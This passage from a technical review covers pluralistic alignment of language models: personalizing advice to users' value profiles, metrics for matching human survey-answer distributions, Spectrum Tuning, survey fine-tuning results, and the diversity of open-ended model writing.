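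The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o mini rated how strongly each response expressed the values relevant to the request. The match is measured as the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's profile. GPT-4o rated the logic of each response from 1 to 5.

| Method | Match with profile | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Prompt with demographics | 0.13 | 3.95 |
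| Prompt with all 19 values | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Prompt with selected values | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Steering | 0.34 | 3.46 |
| Adapters | 0.38 | 3.70 |
| Steering and selected-value prompt | 0.48 | 3.16 |
| Adapters and selected-value prompt | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Telling the model the user's age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation made no real difference. Either these facts predict little about a person's values, or the model used them badly. Either is a reason to ask people about their values rather than infer them from these facts. Giving the model two selected values worked better than giving it the whole profile of 19, presumably because most of the values have little to do with a given request.

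The prompt alone did about as well as the adapters and slightly better than steering, so a developer who wants a simple method has little reason to train anything. The combinations were clearly better, but their responses were less logical according to GPT-4o. The 52 people in a separate study were less critical, giving the combination of adapters and prompt 3.88 for logic, compared with 4.10 for the unpersonalized responses.

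The ratings of value expression are a bigger concern because the prompt defines the selected values, and GPT-4o mini then scores the response against definitions from the same theory. A response could therefore score well by repeating the language of a value without giving different advice. When 51 people rated responses, the selected-value prompt raised their ratings of the selected values from 4.44 to 4.62 on a 6-point scale, while their ratings of other values barely changed. The prompt had the intended effect, but the effect is small enough that many users might not notice it. The human test didn't cover the stronger combinations, and the people whose profiles guided the advice never judged whether it reflected their values.

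The method also works better for some people than others. With adapters and the prompt, the match ranged from 0.41 to 0.61 depending on the user's most important value, and was lowest for people who prioritize self-enhancement values such as power and achievement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that these values conflict with the model's cautious and helpful defaults. If so, a system meant to give personal advice would still steer ambitious users toward priorities that aren't their own. Advice could also reflect the wrong values because a user's profile is outdated, or because the classifier treats a request as raising the same values for everyone.

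The main trends held in Qwen3 8B. The prompts also ranked in the same order in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, where the match was 0.35 with selected values and 0.06 without personalization. Google hasn't published that model's size, and outsiders can't steer it, so the study doesn't show how model size affects any of the three methods.

Good personalization could also work against Overton pluralism. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) split people's answers into separate claims and measured how many of those claims models covered. Coverage fell when the model had information about the user's beliefs. A value profile provides similar information before every conversation, so closely tailored advice might leave out the considerations the user is least likely to think of herself. Poole and Jahanbakhsh add that such advice will probably be more persuasive,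 which would help anyone who has the user's profile and wants to influence her. They recommend getting consent that users can withdraw and telling users when a response has been adapted to their values.

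## Matching the spread of answers in a population

Distributional pluralism means that a model gives each answer as often as people in a population do. Researchers usually test it with multiple-choice surveys, because they know what share of people chose each option.

### Comparing two sets of answers

Suppose a question has four ordered options, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and people choose them 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of the time. A model always picks the last one. The Wasserstein distance is the least amount of movement that turns one set of shares into the other, counting how many steps each share moves:

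0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1

The largest possible distance with four options is 3, so the normalized match is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67.

Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) ignores the order of the options. If P and Q are the two sets of shares, M is their average and H is entropy (a measure of how spread out the shares are), then

JSD = H(M) − [H(P) + H(Q)]/2

With logarithms to base 2, JSD runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for shares that don't overlap. It ignores the order of the options. If everyone answers "very likely", a model that always says "somewhat likely" and one that always says "very unlikely" both get a JSD of 1, although their Wasserstein distances are 1 and 3. JSD therefore suits questions whose options have no order, such as a choice between political parties. The table compares three models with the people in this example.

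| Model's answers (%) | Wasserstein distance | Normalized match | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 100 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.04 |

The even split does best on both measures, even though it uses no information about the population. High scores are therefore easy to overrate. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found that models looked similar to human respondents in a security survey when compared by JSD, but a chi-square test showed large mismatches for most of the models. A match score is more informative when the study also reports what an even split and a second sample of people would score.

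### Answer probabilities and written percentages

Researchers can read the probabilities that a model gives to the option letters, or they can ask it to write a percentage for each option. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) compared the two methods on the World Values Survey. They told three instruction-tuned models with 32 to 72 billion parameters to answer as a typical respondent from each of 66 countries and regions. The written percentages matched the survey answers more closely, with average scores of 0.84 to 0.88, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for the answer probabilities.

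The written percentages did better because the probabilities were concentrated on one or two options. The percentages were not clearly better at identifying the most common answer. On a scale where 0 means one option gets everything and 1 means an even split, people's answers had an average entropy of 0.77. The written percentages were a little too even (0.83 to 0.87), and the probabilities were much too concentrated (0.17 to 0.51).

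The two methods also gave different top answers on 37 percent of questions. A model might write that most Danes would report the friend with the false expense claims, yet recommend talking to her first whenever it answers as a Dane. Its written percentages could match a survey well even if it almost never gave the answer with the highest percentage. The probabilities are therefore the better test of distributional pluralism, while the written percentages test what the model has learned about the population.

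Liu and colleagues propose a weighted average of the two. Across six models and three datasets, it agreed with the model's own top answer 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 71.6 percent for the written percentages. But the share of answers that would have to change to match people's also rose, from 28.8 to 33.8 percent. The average may help predict a survey, but it doesn't describe the model's behavior, because sampling answers from the model wouldn't produce those shares.

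The study also shows how flat percentages can mislead. When OLMo-3.1 32B was not told to represent a country, the percentages it wrote matched Mongolia second-best among the 66 countries and regions, although it had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly over the options, so nearly flat percentages fit them well.

Written percentages usually matched best in a broader comparison too. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on three surveys and compared written percentages with two ways of collecting five separate answers. They then fitted a regression that converts the share a model gives each answer into a prediction of the human share. This raised the match by about 16 percentage points on average, and as few as one to ten example distributions could be enough. In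 the leading models of five families, the three methods averaged between 64 and 81 percent before the regression and about 85 percent after it. This suggests that the regression mostly corrects overconfidence and adds little about what particular groups think, and it made the match worse for some groups.

### Unstable cultural scores

Small changes in how a question is asked can also affect which culture a model seems to resemble. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave 180 survey questions to five leading models of the time. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data.

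The team also told the models to answer as people from 15 countries. With a standard prompt, the models' answers were on average 6.1 times as far from people's answers as the countries were from one another. An optimized prompt reduced this to 1.9 times. The comparison probably exaggerates the models' error. A country's figure apparently averages many people's answers and can fall anywhere on the scale, whereas a model has to pick one option. If a country's average is 0.5 on a four-point scale, the closest answers a model can give are 0.33 and 0.67. A single citizen's answer would often be far from the average too.

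In their last test, Khan and colleagues re-examined the finding in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o values lives differently by country. GPT-4o favored some of 11 countries over others when it had to choose, but answered "no preference" in every comparison when the scale included that option. They conclude that such answers largely result from the format. Training may have taught GPT-4o to choose the neutral option whenever it can, so it may still have preferences. But we can't infer from a forced choice what the model would say with a neutral option available.

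### What instruction tuning does to the spread

Instruction tuning tends to make a model's answers less varied than people's. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, asked models how someone from a given country would answer World Values Survey questions. The base Llama 3 8B scored 0.77 on 1 − JSD, and the instruction-tuned version scored 0.61. Instruction tuning also weakened the Schwartz pattern in the activations of Qwen3.5 9B, though the two effects may have different causes. Reward training is a likely cause of the narrower answers, because it can turn a 60–40 split into near-unanimity.

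Reasoning may narrow the answers further. In a replication of a consumer survey, *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that models gave less varied answers when they reasoned explicitly. It suggests that reasoning commits a model to a single justification. When reasoning makes a model's preferences more stable, some of that stability may therefore come from dropping answers that people do give.

Instruction tuning doesn't seem to remove the information about other answers. When Cao and colleagues trained both versions of Llama 3 on survey data, the instruction-tuned version reached 0.82 and the base version 0.81.

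### Spectrum Tuning

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) introduces a post-training method that rewards a model for matching the whole spread of answers. The data cover more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including survey answers, people's preferences between chatbot replies, collections of poems and random draws from numerical distributions. Each training sequence contains a task description followed by several outputs from the same source in random order, such as one person's answers to a series of questions.

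The method starts from a base model and minimizes

−Σ log P(output | description, earlier outputs)

Only the outputs count toward the loss, not the description or the survey questions. Suppose the model has to predict the first answer to the question from the earlier example, and gives the four options probabilities q₁ to q₄. Its average loss over many people is

−0.1 log q₁ − 0.2 log q₂ − 0.3 log q₃ − 0.4 log q₄

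The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent. A model that gave the last option a probability of 100 percent would have an infinite loss if anyone chose another option. When predicting a person's later answers, the model can also use their earlier ones, for example to infer that the person is religious.

The team tested Spectrum Tuning on seven datasets that weren't used in training, with one model from each of three families. In the 21 comparisons with base models, it did better in 10, about equally well in 10 and worse in 1. The table shows the average JSD (lower is better) over the seven datasets.

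| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.083 | 0.263 | 0.066 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.075 | 0.273 | 0.073 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.090 | 0.150 | 0.068 |

The gain over base models is small, and about half of it comes from one synthetic task about random draws from an urn, so the averages overstate the improvement in matching people. The gap between base and instruction-tuned models is much larger. The instruction-tuned version did worse than the base model in 20 of 21 comparisons, and the exception was Llama on the urn task.

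The JSD scores make base models look more useful than they are, because the scores count only the valid options. Base models put only about half of their probability on those options, while models trained with Spectrum Tuning put more than 90 percent there. Spectrum Tuning also helped on 22 tasks with many correct answers. In 100 attempts with only a description of the task, models trained this way produced an average of 36.7 different valid answers, compared with 11.7 for instruction-tuned models and 5.8 for base models.

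Models trained with Spectrum Tuning generally do worse than instruction-tuned ones on ordinary benchmarks and often ignore requirements such as a word limit. When Sorensen and colleagues applied it to instruction-tuned models instead of base ones, the average JSD was the same (0.069). Like the Llama 3 result, this suggests that instruction tuning hides the spread of human answers without erasing it. They tested only one size per family and nothing above 14 billion parameters, so the study can't show whether larger models would benefit as much.

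### Training on survey data

A more direct approach is to train a model on the share of survey respondents who chose each answer. Cao and colleagues used 150 World Values Survey questions and 46 countries, and adjusted each model's answer probabilities toward those shares. They then tested the models on new countries, new questions, and new questions in new countries.

The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B scored 0.88 to 0.89 on familiar questions in new countries but only about 0.78 on new questions, whether or not the country was also new. On a different survey, by the Pew Research Center, training raised its score from about 0.62 to 0.76.

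Much of the improvement from training has little to do with the country named in the prompt. When the team replaced the country in each prompt with a random one, the trained model's average score fell only from 0.82 to 0.79, still far above its untrained score of 0.61. The model had mostly learned how people in general answer such questions. Even after training, its predictions varied less between countries than people's answers did, so a user comparing Japan with Nigeria would see too small a difference.

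Cao and colleagues found no clear trend with size. The Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 0.65, 0.72 and 0.70 before training, and 0.80, 0.83 and 0.82 after. All three were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which may have made them more alike, and the largest is less than five times the size of the smallest. The result is a good reason not to assume that size helps, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

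Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained base models on more than 3,000 Pew survey questions answered by 22 groups in the United States. They tested the models on Pew questions about new topics and on the General Social Survey, which another organization runs. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from people's answers, where lower is better.

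| Model or comparison | Pew, prompt only | Pew, trained | General Social Survey, prompt only | General Social Survey, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Even split | 0.178 | – | 0.208 | – |
| Second sample of people | 0.031 | – | 0.033 | – |

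With only a prompt, Llama 2 7B did barely better than an even split across the answers. Training helped every model much more than moving from Llama 2 7B to 13B did. Training also nearly closed the gap between Mistral 7B and Llama 3 70B on the Pew questions, although the 70B model kept a clearer lead on the less familiar survey. That lead could come from the model's size or its newer training data.

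The trained models also responded to the group named in the prompt. Llama 2 7B improved about as much for age groups it had never seen as for the groups in its training data. When the prompt named one education level, the model's predictions differed more from the answers of people at more distant education levels, just as real groups' answers do. The untrained model showed no such pattern.

More training data kept helping, with diminishing returns. A quarter of the training set gave 72 to 78 percent of the full improvement. Suh and colleagues fitted a power law and estimate that 25 times as much data, or about 80,000 questions, would bring Mistral 7B's distance down to 0.07. This estimate is very uncertain because the fit covers only a fourfold range of data. The fit also implies that each doubling of the data reduces the distance by only about 7 percent.

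Even a very small model can learn to match survey shares, but its other abilities may suffer. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on political opinions and reduced the average distance between its answers and the survey's on new questions from about 0.22 to 0.13. Training on one topic also improved results on related topics, such as politics and trust in institutions. But a version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost its ability to write creatively. Anyone who trains a general assistant this way should therefore test much more than how well it matches surveys.

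### Language ability and cultural match

More capable models might learn more about each culture, making their answers in Danish, for example, more like those of Danes. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested this in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese in *Multilingual != Multicultural*. They asked models, without naming a country, to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic. They then correlated the share of imagined people in favor of each topic with the share in real surveys.

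In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, better language ability was associated with a better cultural match in all four languages. In three successive OpenAI models, this held only for English, while the relationship was negative for Dutch and unclear for Danish and Portuguese. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that language ability helps up to a threshold, after which other factors matter more. That would explain both results, but it remains a guess because each family has only three models and only some of the Gemma models were trained with distillation.

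A model's consistency when asked again predicted its cultural match better than its language ability did. This may partly reflect noise, since more consistent answers can correlate better with the survey even if the model captures the culture no better. The best correlations were only about 0.4, so none of these models matched the surveys closely in any language.

### Open-ended writing

Surveys give a model a short list of answers, which makes it much easier to match people's answers. In Jo's *Family Feud* test, the model had to produce its own answers to questions such as what people read besides books. Before training, none of its answers matched any human answer on about 30 percent of questions. Training reduced this to 20 percent on new questions.

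Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, measured how much of the variety in human writing also appears in the output of language models. People and models listed uses for a rope, named ten unrelated words, or wrote short Harry Potter stories. The team converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and counted a human response as covered if at least one model response was close to it. As a benchmark, they measured the coverage achieved by a second group of people, equal in number to the model's responses. The table shows the percentage of human responses covered at a temperature of 1, which allows varied output.

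| Writer | Uses for a rope | Unrelated words | Harry Potter stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37 | 67 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 35 | 56 | 54 |
| Ministral 8B | 62 | 45 | 52 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 61 | 46 | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 64 | 55 |
| Second group of people | 89 | 89 | 89 |

Larger models had no consistent advantage, and the smaller Qwen model did better in all three tasks, though not always by much. The models rarely wrote anything far from all the human responses. They mostly stayed near the typical responses, and fell furthest behind people in covering the unusual ones. In the Harry Potter stories, for example, they were more likely to miss passages with characters from outside the series.

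The story comparison is the least closely matched of the three, because the human texts are excerpts that fans wrote for a website, while the models wrote complete stories to a prompt. But in the other two tasks, people and models got similar instructions, and the gap was just as clear. All five models are also instruction-tuned, so we can't tell from the study how much of the narrowness comes from tuning.

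Open-ended writing can reveal differences that a survey misses, such as people's reasons for an answer. Suppose half of employees would report a friend for misconduct at work, some out of fairness to coworkers and others because they fear for their own jobs. A model that recommends reporting in half of its runs, and always cites company rules, would match the survey exactly without giving either group's reason.

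Matching the answers to each question separately also doesn't show how many people feel a conflict between values. Suppose 60 percent of people say that loyalty to friends is very important, and 60 percent say the same about honesty at work. The share who hold both values strongly could be from 20 to 60 percent. A model could match the answers to both questions and still be badly wrong about how many people would find the decision about the friend difficult. The survey scores used by Cao, Suh and Liu and their colleagues can't detect this error because they compare one question at a time.

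One test in *Spectrum Tuning* comes closer, because the model must predict a person's World Values Survey answers from that person's earlier ones. To do this well, the model has to learn which values go together in the same person. Gemma 3 12B predicted 42.6 percent of answers correctly after Spectrum Tuning, compared with 42.1 percent for the base version and 40.4 percent for the instruction-tuned one. The method made the model's probabilities more accurate but hardly improved its best guesses.

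Yang and colleagues' coverage measure doesn't identify reasons either, since two texts can be close in meaning overall but make different arguments. They suggest extending it to free-text survey answers by first extracting the themes. For values, researchers could ask people and models what they would do about the friend and why, then measure how many of the human reasons for each choice the model covers. Asking the same people about several dilemmas would also show which values they prioritize when two conflict.
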